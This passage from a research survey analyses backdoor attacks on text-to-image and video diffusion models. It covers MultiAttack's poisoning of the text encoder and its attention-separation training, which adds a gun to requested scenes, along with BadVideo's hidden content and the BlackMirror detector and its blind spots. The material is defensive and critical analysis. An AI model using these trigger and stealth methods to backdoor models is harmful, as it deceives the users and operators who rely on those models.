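| Same place | 0.4, 0.4, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Frog lost | 0.8, 0.8, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 1.25 |
| Interleaved | 0.8, 0.05, 0.8, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.8, 0.05, 0.8 | 0.05 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Side by side | 0.8, 0.8, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The lowest overlap occurs when the frog has almost no attention at all. *Training-Free Layout-to-Image Generation with Marginal Attention Constraints* (2024) reports a real case of this. Removing overlap between objects in neighbouring boxes sometimes made an object's attention vanish, and the method needed another term to prevent it. Bao and colleagues' second loss term has this purpose:

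1 − min(max O, max P)

This measure uses smoothed attention maps and is nearly the same as the one in Attend-and-Excite. It is high when either word lacks a region of strong attention, so it penalizes leaving out the frog.

Neither term rules out the interleaved arrangement, in which both words are strong and barely overlap but each object is in pieces. A compactness penalty favours the side-by-side arrangement by adding the spread to the loss. Bao and colleagues didn't use one, but *Semantic-Preserving Multi-Object Coexistence* added one when it adapted their overlap term for MultiAttack.

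Researchers disagree about how much compactness matters. According to *DepthArb* (2026), an object's attention can remain too spread out even after the method separates it from other objects' attention, which makes the object look unstable. *InfSplign* (2025) also penalizes spread, on the grounds that widely scattered attention indicates uncertainty about the object's position and may leave the object faint or missing. Marioriyad and colleagues found that missing objects were linked less strongly to spread than to overlap. Adding terms for spread or strength to their overlap losses improved the results only slightly.

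Two objects can touch without sharing a region, so keeping their attention maps apart doesn't have to push them far apart in the picture. In one of Marioriyad and colleagues' examples, a pizza stayed on its plate.

### What training achieved

Bao and colleagues trained only the matrices that compute the keys in cross-attention. The keys affect only where a word's attention falls. When the team also trained the value matrices, image quality dropped sharply (FID rose to 445), and the detector found both objects in only 0.4% of the images.

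The table gives their main results on the 276 prompts. A picture counted as a success if the detector found both objects, each with more than 70% confidence.

| Method | Both objects detected | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 20.9% | 32.96 |
| Attend-and-Excite | 38.3% | 45.65 |
| Training with the overlap term only | 36.3% | 36.33 |
| Training with the strengthening term only | 37.4% | 42.84 |
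| Training with both terms | 41.0% | 36.85 |
| Both terms applied during generation | 44.1% | 41.74 |

Training with both terms almost doubled the success rate, but more than half of the pictures still failed. The FID column measures how much the pictures differ from Stable Diffusion's own pictures of single objects. This favours the unaltered model, which often draws only one object, so the column is more useful for comparing the other methods. Of these, the overlap term reduced picture quality the least.

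The 41.0% also comes from models the team tuned separately for each pair of objects. To test whether a model could learn to separate objects in general, the team trained one on 200 kinds of animals and objects together, then tested it on pairs made from 20 other kinds. Even with the detector's threshold lowered to 30%, its success rate was 29.4%, up from 20.3% before training. Some of what it learned carried over to new objects, but it still failed to draw most pairs. It also began to confuse the meanings of words such as "mouse", which can be an animal or a computer device.

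Marioriyad and colleagues call overlapping attention the root cause of missing objects. They measured the strength, spread and overlap of attention on 190 two-object prompts, and overlap was the best predictor of failure. They then reduced overlap during generation on prompts with other objects. When they used the OP/(O + P) measure, summed here over the whole picture, people rated 67.6% of the requested objects as complete. A measure that moves the centres of the two attention maps apart raised this to 70.2%. Attend-and-Excite, which only strengthens words with weak attention, reached 57.9%.

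This is good evidence that overlap matters, but calling it the "root cause" goes too far. In Bao and colleagues' test, strengthening weak words worked about as well as reducing overlap. The two problems are also hard to separate, because when two words overlap in a region, one can weaken the other there.

### Whether newer models still have the problem

In GenEval, a benchmark from 2023, 99 of the 553 prompts test whether a model can draw two different objects (*UniEvo-VL*, 2026). An object-detection model checks whether each picture contains what the prompt asked for (*Normalizing Trajectory Models*, 2026).

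By 2026, this test had become too easy to tell good models apart. *EPIC* (2026), which proposes a method for making pictures follow complex prompts, calls GenEval "substantially saturated". GenEval's detector rejected 16 of the method's pictures for two-object prompts, but GPT-5.5 rated all 16 correct, so the remaining errors in that category may have been the detector's. However, the pictures came from a system with extra help, and an AI model checked them, so the result doesn't show how often an ordinary model succeeds.

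Researchers have since moved on to harder prompts. GenEval2, from 2025, has 800 of them at eight levels of complexity. In August 2026, *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) compared four recent generators on 48 detailed descriptions:

| Model | Score out of 100 | Unmet requirements per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image (Nano Banana Pro) | 84.8 | 0.5 |
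| FLUX.2 | 82.3 | 0.5 |
| Ideogram 3.0 | 65.7 | 1.4 |
| Hunyuan 3.0 | 63.3 | 1.4 |

One description asked for a modern kitchen with exactly four chairs and two stools. FLUX.2 scored 93.2 on it, while Hunyuan 3.0 miscounted most of the objects and scored 3.6. This benchmark doesn't test two-object prompts separately, but a model that misses one requirement in every two detailed descriptions can probably draw a cat and a frog together most of the time.

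Words still compete with each other, though. *FOCUS* (2025) studied this in FLUX.1 [dev], a diffusion transformer, with prompts such as one for a dachshund and a corgi on a rug. Two dogs are harder to keep apart than a dog and a bench because they share many features. The method rewards the model for placing the attention of different subjects in different regions, much like the overlap losses for Stable Diffusion. *ATLAS* (2026) applies a similar separation measure to autoregressive generators, which build a picture by predicting it in parts instead of removing noise. *Training-free Conditional Object Composition for Multi-object Image Generation with Diffusion Models* (2026) uses overlapping attention to decide which object a model should generate separately before combining it with the others.

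These papers propose remedies, so they concentrate on cases that fail and can't show how common such failures are. Together with the benchmarks, they suggest that the difficulty has shifted from simple pairs to similar subjects, exact numbers and crowded scenes. But Stable Diffusion v1.4, which many backdoor researchers still use, hasn't changed since 2022, so it still has trouble with simple pairs.

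## An attack built to keep the requested object (2026)

In May 2026 the journal *Mathematics* published *Semantic-Preserving Multi-Object Coexistence*, by five researchers at Hunan University of Science and Technology. Their attack, MultiAttack, adds a preset object to whatever scene the user asked for. In the main experiment the object is a gun, so if a triggered prompt describes a dog on the grass, the model should draw the dog, the grass and a gun. Stable Diffusion often fails to draw two objects even when the prompt names both, so the attack also retrains the model to draw them together.

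### The case against replacement

The researchers argue that earlier attacks leave out the requested object to show the target, and that both people and programs can detect the mismatch. One such program they cite is OWL-ViT, an open-vocabulary detector that searches a picture for a region matching a text query such as "dog". An operator could run it for every object named in a prompt and withhold any picture in which one is missing.

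The argument fits overrides and object replacements well, but the paper exaggerates how crude earlier work was. Its abstract claims that existing attacks typically produce a fixed image, yet its own table of eight earlier attacks lists only one that does and five that replace an object. The table also lists BadT2I only as an object replacement and *Rickrolling the Artist* only as an override, although BadT2I's corner patch and the attribute attack in *Rickrolling the Artist* both keep the requested objects.

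In MultiAttack, the attacker trains both the text encoder and the denoising network, then uploads the finished model. The researchers considered methods like Attend-and-Excite, which correct an image while the model generates it, but rejected them as too slow. More basically, an attacker who supplies only the weights doesn't usually control the program that runs them, so the ability to generate both objects has to be in the weights.

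### Teaching the encoder to add an object

The attack on the encoder uses a fixed teacher and a student that learns from it, as *Rickrolling the Artist* did. The quantity to minimise is

L_text = α · d(T\*(ŷ), T(w)) + d(T\*(y), T(y))

where T is the teacher, T\* the student, y a clean prompt, ŷ the same prompt with the trigger, and w the same prompt with the attacker's object written in. The distance d is one minus the cosine similarity, so it is zero when two vectors point the same way. The weight α sets how much the backdoor counts relative to normal behaviour.

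When the prompt "a dog on the grass" contains the trigger, the student has to produce roughly what the teacher produces for "a dog and a gun on the grass". For "a book on a shelf", the target is the teacher's output for "a book and a gun on a shelf". Because the target changes with every prompt, the student has to learn to add a gun to whatever else the prompt describes, rather than learn one fixed output.

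The researchers contrast this with earlier methods that map every triggered prompt to the same target. The override does this, but the attribute attack from 2022 already built its target from the user's own prompt, by changing a word rather than inserting one as MultiAttack does.

This training leaves the denoising network clean. The network receives approximately the vectors that an open request for a dog and a gun would produce, so it should fail about as often as it does on such requests. In the paper's example, the attention for the two words overlaps, and the gun may be incomplete or absent.

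### Keeping the two objects apart

The rest of the attack, which the paper calls backdoor enhancement, retrains the keys and values in the cross-attention layers. If O is the attention map of the requested object and P that of the added one, the training minimises

L_db = max(OP / (O + P)) + compact(O) + compact(P)

The overlap term comes from Bao and colleagues' *Separate-and-Enhance*. The compactness penalty is the spread of a word's attention around its centre, measured here in two dimensions. Nothing fixes the position of that centre, so the network still determines the layout.

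The paper calls the intended result "spatial orthogonality". Two lists of numbers are orthogonal if the products of their matching entries add up to zero. Attention is never negative, so the sum is zero only if no region attends to both words.

MultiAttack also has a regularization term like the one in BadT2I. This may be why it can retrain the values, even though retraining them ruined the pictures when Bao and colleagues tried it.

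MultiAttack's loss lacks the term that Bao and colleagues used to strengthen attention to each object. Its theoretical justification is that lower overlap leads the model to separate the objects, but overlap would also fall if the model dropped the gun altogether. The compactness penalty doesn't prevent this, because it depends only on the shape of each attention map, not its strength. The evidence that the loss works therefore comes from the experiments, in which the gun appeared more often.

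In the published procedure, only the encoder responds to the trigger, although the paper also describes the separation as a "conditional response" to it. The denoising network is trained without the trigger, on the vectors of a prompt that names both objects. The retrained network should therefore also be better at drawing a dog and a gun for a user who requests both.

### Results with a gun as the target

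The team tested two kinds of trigger, a rare meaningless token and a homoglyph, on prompts for eight objects: a backpack, a bear, a book, a cat, a dog, a hedgehog, a monkey and a panda. A detector trained on ImageNet-21K, a very large collection of labelled pictures, then checked each generated picture for the requested object and the gun. A picture counted towards the ASR if the detector found the gun, and towards the visual stealth score (VSS) if it found both objects, each with a confidence above 0.5.

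For comparison, the team adapted Rickrolling and EvilEdit, whose original versions discard the requested object. The team gave both attacks the target "a photo of [object] and a gun", where [object] is the object the user requested. According to the paper, this makes the comparison fairer.

| Attack | Gun (ASR) | Requested object | Both (VSS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, adapted | 73.8% | 96.1% | 70.6% |
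| EvilEdit, adapted | 73.5% | 95.5% | 70.0% |
| MultiAttack, encoder training only, rare token | 71.4% | 93.8% | 67.3% |
| MultiAttack, encoder training only, homoglyph | 72.4% | 93.5% | 68.1% |
| MultiAttack, complete, rare token | 85.8% | 94.9% | 81.9% |
| MultiAttack, complete, homoglyph | 86.6% | 94.6% | 82.6% |

The abstract reports gains of 13.1% in ASR and 12.6% in VSS over "state-of-the-art baselines". These are the homoglyph version's gains over EvilEdit in percentage points, and the relative increase is about 18% on both measures. The gains over Rickrolling, which did slightly better than EvilEdit, are 12.8 and 12.0 points.

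According to the paper, the attention training raised ASR by 14.4 percentage points in the rare-token version and VSS by 14.5 points in the homoglyph version. Without this training, MultiAttack did slightly worse than both adapted baselines, so the encoder training contributed nothing to its lead. This isn't surprising, because Rickrolling with a combined target is almost the same method as the encoder training alone.

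The size of the improvement depended on the object. With the rare token, attention training raised the share of pictures containing a gun from 52% to 78% for hedgehogs, but only from 75% to 80% for monkeys. If the team generated 100 pictures per object, as it did in another test, the five-point gain for monkeys could be chance.

The team repeated the comparison with two other targets. They chose a knife for its fine detail and a car because it competes with other objects for space. The homoglyph version had a VSS of 72.1% with the knife, against 62.3% for the better baseline, and 70.8% with the car, against 60.7%.

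### More guns, but no fewer missing cats

The three rates in the table also determine how often each object appeared alone. The next table gives the shares for the gun under both of the team's detectors, using the homoglyph version of MultiAttack.

| Detector | Attack | Both | Requested object only | Gun only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21K | Rickrolling, adapted | 70.6% | 25.5% | 3.2% | 0.7% |
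| ImageNet-21K | EvilEdit, adapted | 70.0% | 25.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| ImageNet-21K | MultiAttack | 82.6% | 12.0% | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| OWL-ViT | Rickrolling, adapted | 41.6% | 35.7% | 14.7% | 8.0% |
| OWL-ViT | EvilEdit, adapted | 41.3% | 35.3% | 14.7% | 8.7% |
| OWL-ViT | MultiAttack | 54.2% | 17.9% | 21.4% | 6.5% |

The researchers set out to avoid pictures that show a gun without the requested cat. According to the ImageNet-21K detector, MultiAttack produced slightly more of these than either baseline. Among pictures with a gun, the requested object also appeared in 95.4% for MultiAttack, 95.7% for Rickrolling and 95.2% for EvilEdit. MultiAttack therefore scored higher because it drew the gun more often, not because it was better at keeping the requested object.

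Most of the gain came from pictures that would otherwise have shown only the requested object. A user who asks for a cat and gets only a cat has no reason to suspect anything, but the picture counts as a failure under the VSS because the gun is missing. The score combines the attack's success with its stealth, and nearly all of the improvement here is in success. This still matters to an attacker, because about one triggered prompt in seven now fails to produce a gun, down from one in four.

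The car is an exception. EvilEdit drew the car without the requested object in 13.8% of pictures, and MultiAttack did so in 7.1%. When a car appeared, the requested object also appeared 90.9% of the time with MultiAttack, 88.1% with Rickrolling and 81.5% with EvilEdit. Separating the attention seems to protect the requested object when the added object is large. With the knife, the difference was only one or two points.

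MultiAttack still had the highest VSS under OWL-ViT, the stricter detector, at 0.542 compared with 0.416 for Rickrolling and 0.413 for EvilEdit. The researchers conclude that their attack loses less than the others under strict detection. This is true of the gun, but VSS fell by about the same number of points for all three attacks, and detection of the requested objects fell more for MultiAttack. OWL-ViT found those objects in 72.1% of MultiAttack's pictures, compared with 77.3% of Rickrolling's and 76.6% of EvilEdit's.

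This weakens the argument for the attack, because the researchers had named OWL-ViT as the kind of program that could expose replacement. An operator who used it to check for the requested objects would reject more of MultiAttack's pictures than of either adapted baseline's. The paper suggests instead that MultiAttack may give such programs fewer inconsistencies to find. It doesn't report how often OWL-ViT misses objects in a clean model's pictures, so it's unclear how many of these rejections would stand out from ordinary false alarms.

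Any of the attacks in the table should pass this check far more often than the original versions of Rickrolling and EvilEdit. But most of that improvement comes from writing the requested object into the target, which was enough to make Rickrolling keep the object 96% of the time.

### Whether a user would notice the gun

The researchers define visual stealth as the presence of both objects, so a gun floating above a cat scores the same as one half hidden on a shelf behind the cat. The detector doesn't measure whether the added object is the right size, matches the lighting or belongs in the scene. In *Silent Branding Attack*, people easily spotted pasted logos but accepted blended ones of similar size, so these details can determine whether people notice an addition.

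The team did not ask people to judge the pictures. In a useful test, participants would see a prompt and a picture, with no mention of backdoors, and say whether anything is wrong. Some pictures would come from a clean model, some from a replacement attack and some from MultiAttack. If participants complained about MultiAttack's pictures less often than about the replacements, keeping the requested object would have helped hide the backdoor. If they complained about MultiAttack's pictures much more often than about the clean ones, the backdoor would still be noticeable.

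Users would probably complain if the target were a gun. A gun beside a hedgehog stands out even to someone who hasn't seen the prompt, and that viewer might find a gun alone less strange. A weapons filter could also flag the picture with or without the hedgehog. The car would fit more plausibly into many outdoor scenes, but the team didn't test everyday objects, such as a cup on a table, that a user might accept as part of the background.

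The homoglyph worked as well as the rare token and is the better trigger for deceiving someone else, because ordinary users don't type the rare token. However, Chew and colleagues' rewording defence, which begins by replacing look-alike letters, should remove the homoglyph.

### One model for each requested object

In the ablation, which removed the attention training to measure its effect, the team trained eight separate models, one for each requested object. The paper describes the main comparison as using one model for each trigger, but the results of that comparison match the averages over the eight models to the third decimal place. The main scores therefore seem to come from models tuned for the specific object in the prompt, which is an important limit on the results.

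An attacker who uploads one model doesn't know which objects its users will ask for. If a user asked for an object the attention training didn't cover, MultiAttack might do no better than encoder training alone, which gave a VSS of about 68%. Bao and colleagues' training also helped much less with objects it hadn't covered.

The paper's test of crowded prompts might partly answer this. It reports that the average VSS stayed above 0.82 as the number of requested objects increased. It would be remarkable if all the requested objects survived, since plain Stable Diffusion did much worse with three objects than with two in Marioriyad and colleagues' tests. But the definition of the VSS mentions only one requested object. If a picture meant to show three requested objects counts as a success when the detector finds the gun and any one of them, the result doesn't show that the whole request survived.

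The description could also mean that the researchers tuned one model for more and more objects, without putting more objects into each prompt. They refer to steps in "the enhancement process" and attribute small changes in the score to differences between kinds of objects. On this reading, the test is good evidence that one model can handle several kinds of request, but it provides no evidence about crowded scenes.

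The prompts in all these tests were short and followed a fixed pattern, with small variations such as an extra opening phrase. Real users write longer and messier descriptions, and the researchers list more realistic prompts and complex scenes as future work.

### Effects on clean prompts

To check normal behaviour, the team generated pictures from 10,000 photo captions without the trigger.

| Model | FID | CLIP score |
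|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17.46 | 26.10 |
| EvilEdit, adapted | 17.87 | 25.89 |
| Rickrolling, adapted | 19.15 | 25.55 |
| MultiAttack, rare token | 18.50 | 25.77 |
| MultiAttack, homoglyph | 18.59 | 25.47 |

The paper's discussion gives MultiAttack's difference from the clean model as 0.41 in FID and 0.21 in CLIP score, but those numbers match EvilEdit's row. MultiAttack's FID rose by 1.04 or 1.13, and its CLIP score fell by 0.33 or 0.63, depending on the trigger. The abstract's claim that FID rose by less than 1.2 and the CLIP score fell by less than 1 is accurate. These changes are small, but EvilEdit's were smaller on both measures.

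The changes were larger when the team examined one kind of object at a time. For cats, it compared 100 reference pictures from the clean model with 100 more from the same model. This gave an FID of 43.95, which measures how much cat pictures vary without a backdoor. With the backdoored models, the FID was 53.36 for the rare token and 58.13 for the homoglyph. The average over the eight objects rose from 46.42 to 50.61 for the rare token and 53.24 for the homoglyph. The paper's discussion mentions only the bear, for which the rare-token version raised the FID by 0.62, the smallest increase.

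FID is unreliable with only 100 pictures. The average CLIP score fell by at most 0.26, so the pictures still showed the right things. Even so, the pictures of cats and dogs changed more than a new random start would explain. A user probably wouldn't notice, but someone with a clean copy of the model might be able to measure the change.

*When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* reports that poisoning a text encoder distorts the meaning of prompts that contain no trigger. The distortion centres on the attacker's target and spreads to related concepts. If MultiAttack has the same effect, clean prompts about rifles or holsters might show more damage than prompts about pandas. The tests would probably miss this damage, because none of their eight objects is close in meaning to a gun.

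### Surviving further training

The team also continued to train the backdoored models on ordinary captioned photographs, as a user might do to adapt a model or remove a suspected backdoor. It tried both full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, and LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

The VSS was still above 0.7 after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning with LoRA, but full fine-tuning substantially weakened the attack after 4,000 steps. The researchers explain that LoRA changes too little to disturb the backdoor, whereas full fine-tuning eventually overwrites it.

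A score just above 0.7 would be close to the 0.67 or 0.68 that encoder training achieved alone, so LoRA may have removed much of what the attention training added while leaving the encoder's response to the trigger intact. Full fine-tuning is the better defence, but it needs more memory and computing power, and few people who download a model to save on training costs will want to do it.

### Other attacks that add to the requested scene

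A year earlier, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had combined requested and unrequested content in generated videos in *BadVideo*. They pointed out that a short prompt leaves most of a video unspecified, including the background and how it changes over time. In one example, the user asks for a man loading boxes of strawberries into a car. The triggered video shows this, but also billboards whose political content gradually turns into an insult. Other targets split an offensive word between frames, so that no single frame contains it, or slowly make the scene unsettling.

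BadVideo leaves the text encoder unchanged and trains the denoising network on videos that contain both the requested scene and the attacker's addition. The paper tests the attack on two open models, LaVie and Open-Sora, and uses a multimodal language model (one that can also examine pictures) to judge the results. Between 71.0% and 76.4% of the triggered videos kept the requested content. With the same kind of extra training but no backdoor, the rate was 78.5% for LaVie and 89.6% for Open-Sora. The backdoor lowered the rate by at most 6 points for LaVie and by 15 to 19 points for Open-Sora.

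Volunteers found the attacker's content in 79.5% to 93.5% of the videos they watched. They were looking for it, so these figures measure whether the content was recognisable, not whether an unsuspecting viewer would have noticed it.

BadVideo reports the requested and the added content separately. For the split word on LaVie, the language model found the target in 84.3% of videos and the requested content in 74.2%. If both rates describe the same videos, the share with both could be from 58.5% to 74.2%. The VSS has an advantage here because it counts how often the two appear together.

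The team also asked a language model to look for anything in the frames that the prompt hadn't mentioned. It flagged 18% of the backdoored videos and 22% of the clean ones, so it did no better than guessing. Ordinary videos are full of things nobody requested. A message on a billboard in a street scene is therefore much less conspicuous than a gun beside a cat. GPT-4o did better when the team gave it 16 frames of each video and warned it that harmful content might develop over time, but it still caught only 52% of the backdoored videos.

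Two attacks on image generators from 2026 sound similar but have different aims. Chen and colleagues' semantic-level backdoors use targets with several entities to keep the words' attention maps from all becoming alike, because some detectors can identify a backdoor by that similarity. Drawing several of the attacker's objects doesn't by itself preserve the object the user requested. *Awakening the Hydra* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how several backdoors can coexist in one model, but each still turns one concept into another.

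As of early October 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated the MultiAttack experiments. The paper includes no tests of the attack against detectors of triggered prompts. Li and colleagues, who published their detector in September, tested it on BadT2I, EvilEdit, Rickrolling and two attacks from 2026, but not on MultiAttack.

MultiAttack also leaves tests on SDXL and transformer-based models to future work. Newer models are better at drawing two objects, so an attacker might not need the attention training. But in a model with several text encoders, such as Stable Diffusion 3, the attacker would first have to work out which to alter.

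## Detectors that compare the picture with the prompt (2026)

UFID compares pictures only with one another, so it misses a model that draws a different zebra each time someone asks for a cat. In March 2026, *BlackMirror* proposed a detector that compares each picture with its prompt. The defender only needs to send prompts to the model and look at the results, without access to the model's weights.

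The method relies on two properties of backdoors: a triggered picture differs visibly from its prompt, and the difference remains when other parts of the prompt change.

### Matched, lost and new objects

A language model lists the objects named in the prompt. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, then lists the objects in the picture five times, and the detector keeps only those that appear in at least three lists. The researchers added this vote to remove background clutter, assuming that an attacker's change is usually easy to see.

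The language model then compares the two lists. It treats two descriptions as the same object if they are synonyms or if one is a kind of the other, so "sofa" matches "couch". Matched objects are on both lists, lost objects are only in the prompt, and new objects are only in the picture.

For the prompt "a cat on a sofa", the results might look like this:

| Picture | Matched | Lost | New |
|---|---|---|---|
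| Clean model | cat, sofa | none | cushion |
| Backdoor replaces the cat with a dog | sofa | cat | dog |
| Backdoor adds a gun | cat, sofa | none | gun, cushion |

The clean picture also differs from its prompt, which didn't include a cushion, so flagging every difference would be useless. When the team tried this, the detector flagged an average of 93% of clean prompts, and all of them in seven of the eight tests.

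### Checking which differences persist

To test whether a difference is due to chance, the detector randomly deletes matched objects from the prompt and generates five new pictures from the shortened prompts. The researchers reason that a matched object has nothing to do with the trigger, so deleting it changes the scene but leaves the backdoor active.

The vision-language model then answers a yes-or-no question about each suspicious object in each new picture, such as whether the picture contains a gun. The detector turns the answer into a probability:

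s = exp(l_yes) / (exp(l_yes) + exp(l_no))

Here l_yes and l_no are the raw scores the model gives to the two answers. The stability score of a new object o is its average probability of being present in the N pictures:

S_new(o) = (1/N) · Σᵢ sᵢ(o)

For a lost object, it is the average probability of being absent:

S_lost(o) = (1/N) · Σᵢ (1 − sᵢ(o))

The detector flags the prompt if the highest score among the new and lost objects exceeds a threshold τ. Suppose the picture with the added gun also has a cushion that appeared by chance, and the detector checks both objects in four variants. The probabilities in this example are invented.

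| New object | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Variant 4 | Stability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.675 |
| Cushion | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.325 |

The prompt's score is 0.675, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag it because of the gun. The cushion alone would not be enough. However, the paper's default threshold is 0.999, so the detector would miss this gun. At that threshold, the vision-language model has to be almost certain that the object is present in every variant, and a single picture without it keeps the score too low.

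The researchers set the threshold this high to limit false alarms. At 0.5, the detector caught every triggered prompt in the four tests classed as object replacement, but it also flagged between 28% and 50% of the clean prompts. Raising the threshold to 0.9999 made the detector miss half of the triggered prompts for BadT2I's object swap.

Deleting matched objects should also help the detector ignore an ordinary mistake. If a clean model draws the sofa but omits the cat because the two words compete for attention, removing "sofa" from the prompt gives the cat a better chance of appearing, so it is no longer consistently missing.

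Besides checking objects, the detector checks for any region of the picture that looks pasted in or out of place, and for an artistic style that the prompt didn't request. It flags a prompt if any of the three checks finds a difference that persists.

### Results against other detectors

The team tested the detector on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with eight attacks, and half the prompts contained a trigger. The table gives F1 scores in per cent for four detectors and the share of clean prompts that BlackMirror flagged.

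| Attack | What changes | UFID | T2IShield | NaviT2I | BlackMirror | BlackMirror's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VillanDiffusion* | everything | 90.9 | 88.6 | 87.1 | 80.0 | 28.1% |
| *Rickrolling*, override | everything | 94.6 | 69.7 | 92.2 | 98.0 | 4.0% |
| Personalization | one object | 63.0 | 69.7 | 92.0 | 97.8 | 0.0% |
| EvilEdit | one object | 60.9 | 42.9 | 68.9 | 85.7 | 10.3% |
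| BadT2I, object | one object | 66.7 | 44.0 | 87.0 | 87.0 | 14.3% |
| BadT2I, patch | corner patch | 68.9 | 22.2 | 92.9 | 90.6 | 16.0% |
| *Rickrolling*, attribute | style | 62.5 | 35.6 | 88.7 | 90.9 | 20.0% |
| BadT2I, style | style | 71.0 | 5.9 | 88.4 | 85.7 | 28.0% |
| Average | | 72.3 | 47.3 | 87.1 | 89.5 | 15.1% |

If half of the prompts contain a trigger, a detector that flags every prompt has an F1 score of 66.7%. UFID's scores for the six narrower attacks are all close to that. UFID's own measurements show why: the average similarity between pictures rose from 0.82 for clean prompts to 0.94 for triggered ones with *VillanDiffusion*, but only from 0.75 to 0.76 with BadT2I's object swap.

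BlackMirror did much better on these attacks. It did worse than UFID on *VillanDiffusion*, where UFID raised no false alarms because the triggered pictures were nearly identical.

NaviT2I, which needs the model's weights, came close to BlackMirror on average and had a lower false alarm rate (9.3% compared with 15.1%). BlackMirror's largest advantage over it was on EvilEdit. GrainPS also needs the weights, and looks for words whose effect in the attention layers doesn't fit their meaning. The team reports results for it on only four of the attacks, where its average F1 score was 91.3%, compared with 90.4% for BlackMirror.

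These comparisons are less precise than the decimals suggest. *BlackMirror* mentions 200 prompts for each target, but its percentages fit a test of about 50 pictures per attack. For EvilEdit, for example, they match a detector that caught 18 of 21 triggered pictures and wrongly flagged 3 of 29 clean ones. With so few pictures, a single one would change either rate by several points. *BlackMirror* also states that false alarms stayed below 5% on object replacement, but its own table contradicts this for BadT2I and EvilEdit.

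The team counted a triggered picture as clean if the attacker's target didn't appear in it. The results therefore show how well the detector catches a backdoor that has worked, not how often it recognises a triggered prompt. That is a reasonable measure for an operator who wants to keep bad pictures from users.

A second round of tests with different targets gave a similar average F1 score of 88.5%, so the high threshold doesn't seem to suit only the original targets. The same vision-language model used directly, without the lists and extra pictures, averaged only 69.3%, so most of the improvement came from the procedure.

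On two graphics cards, BlackMirror took 25.5 seconds per prompt, compared with 24.0 for UFID. Both spend most of that time generating extra pictures, so screening every request with either one would require a lot of computing. False alarms would also be a problem. If one prompt in 1,000 contained a trigger, a false-alarm rate of 15.1% would flag about 150 clean prompts for each prompt with a trigger.

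### Whether a replaced object is easy to notice

Before building their detector, the researchers tried a much simpler test that flags a picture if its CLIP similarity to the prompt is too low. The table gives the average similarity for clean and triggered pictures.

| Attack | What changes | Clean | Triggered | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalization | dog to cat | 0.316 | 0.213 | 0.103 |
| *VillanDiffusion* | everything | 0.292 | 0.198 | 0.094 |
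| *Rickrolling*, override | everything | 0.318 | 0.251 | 0.068 |
| EvilEdit | dog to cat | 0.317 | 0.277 | 0.040 |
| *Rickrolling*, attribute | style | 0.320 | 0.292 | 0.028 |
| BadT2I, object | dog to cat | 0.321 | 0.305 | 0.016 |
| BadT2I, style | style | 0.321 | 0.319 | 0.002 |
| BadT2I, patch | corner patch | 0.321 | 0.320 | <0.001 |

*BlackMirror* concludes that whole-picture similarity separates *VillanDiffusion*'s pictures from clean ones, but not BadT2I's or EvilEdit's, because these two attacks leave most of the scene as requested. The numbers support this well for BadT2I but less well for EvilEdit, whose drop in similarity is more than twice that of BadT2I's object swap. The CLIP test detected EvilEdit with an F1 score of 73.7%, close to its 75.8% on *VillanDiffusion*.

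The personalization attack is a clear exception. It replaces only one object, yet the similarity fell further than it did for *VillanDiffusion*. Three of the attacks in the table turn a dog into a cat, and they lowered the similarity by 0.016, 0.040 and 0.103, so the drop evidently depends on an attack's side effects as well as its target.

The team says that attacks that replace a single object are harder to detect than those that return a fixed picture, but the MultiAttack paper calls such a replacement "a glaring anomaly".

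These claims apply to different observers. Someone who asked for a dog and got a cat would easily notice the swap, and a program that searches the picture for each object in the prompt would detect it too. The MultiAttack paper is referring to both of these. A program that compares whole pictures with one another, or that computes one similarity score for the picture and the prompt, can easily miss the swap. *BlackMirror* describes programs of this kind and argues that they are the wrong tool.

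BlackMirror's results support the MultiAttack paper's view of programs that check individual objects. Once the detector compared objects instead of whole pictures, it caught most replacements, but it caught only 52% when BadT2I turned motorbikes into bicycles. The language model may have matched the two because "bike" can mean either.

Keeping the requested object therefore helps an attacker mainly against users and object-level checks. UFID and the CLIP test already miss many replacements, so an attacker who faces only these two tests has less reason to use a coexistence attack.

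### What an added object leaves to detect

The tests of BlackMirror don't include an attack that adds an object beside the requested ones, so its likely performance against one can only be inferred. In the example of the cat on the sofa, replacing the cat with a dog gives the detector two signals, the missing cat and the unrequested dog, and either can reveal the attack. If the attack keeps the cat and adds a gun, the gun is the only signal.

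The remaining signal becomes more stable as the attack becomes more reliable. In its main test, the homoglyph version of MultiAttack produced a gun for 86.6% of triggered prompts. If each of the detector's five variants independently had that chance of containing a gun, all five would contain one 0.866⁵ = 49% of the time. With the encoder training alone, which produced a gun in 72.4% of pictures, all five would contain one 20% of the time. At the default threshold, which requires a gun in every variant, the attention training that made MultiAttack more successful would also more than double the chance of catching it.

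These figures are only a rough guide. The detector deletes matched objects, such as a cat, from its variants, and a gun may appear more often without the cat. The vision-language model might also miss a badly drawn gun, which would lower the score.

Deleting the names of matched objects from the prompt could also make the detector miss coexistence attacks, which keep the requested object. When EvilEdit, a replacement attack, responds to "beautiful cat" by drawing a zebra, the picture contains no cat, so the detector never deletes the word "cat" and the trigger stays intact. In a coexistence attack, the requested object does appear, so the detector may delete its name. If the trigger depends on that name, the deletion switches off the backdoor and the added object disappears, as a chance addition would. This could happen with an existing type of trigger, because the two-word triggers of Naseh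 and colleagues often include a noun such as "professor". A defender could avoid the problem by deleting different words in different variants and comparing the results separately.

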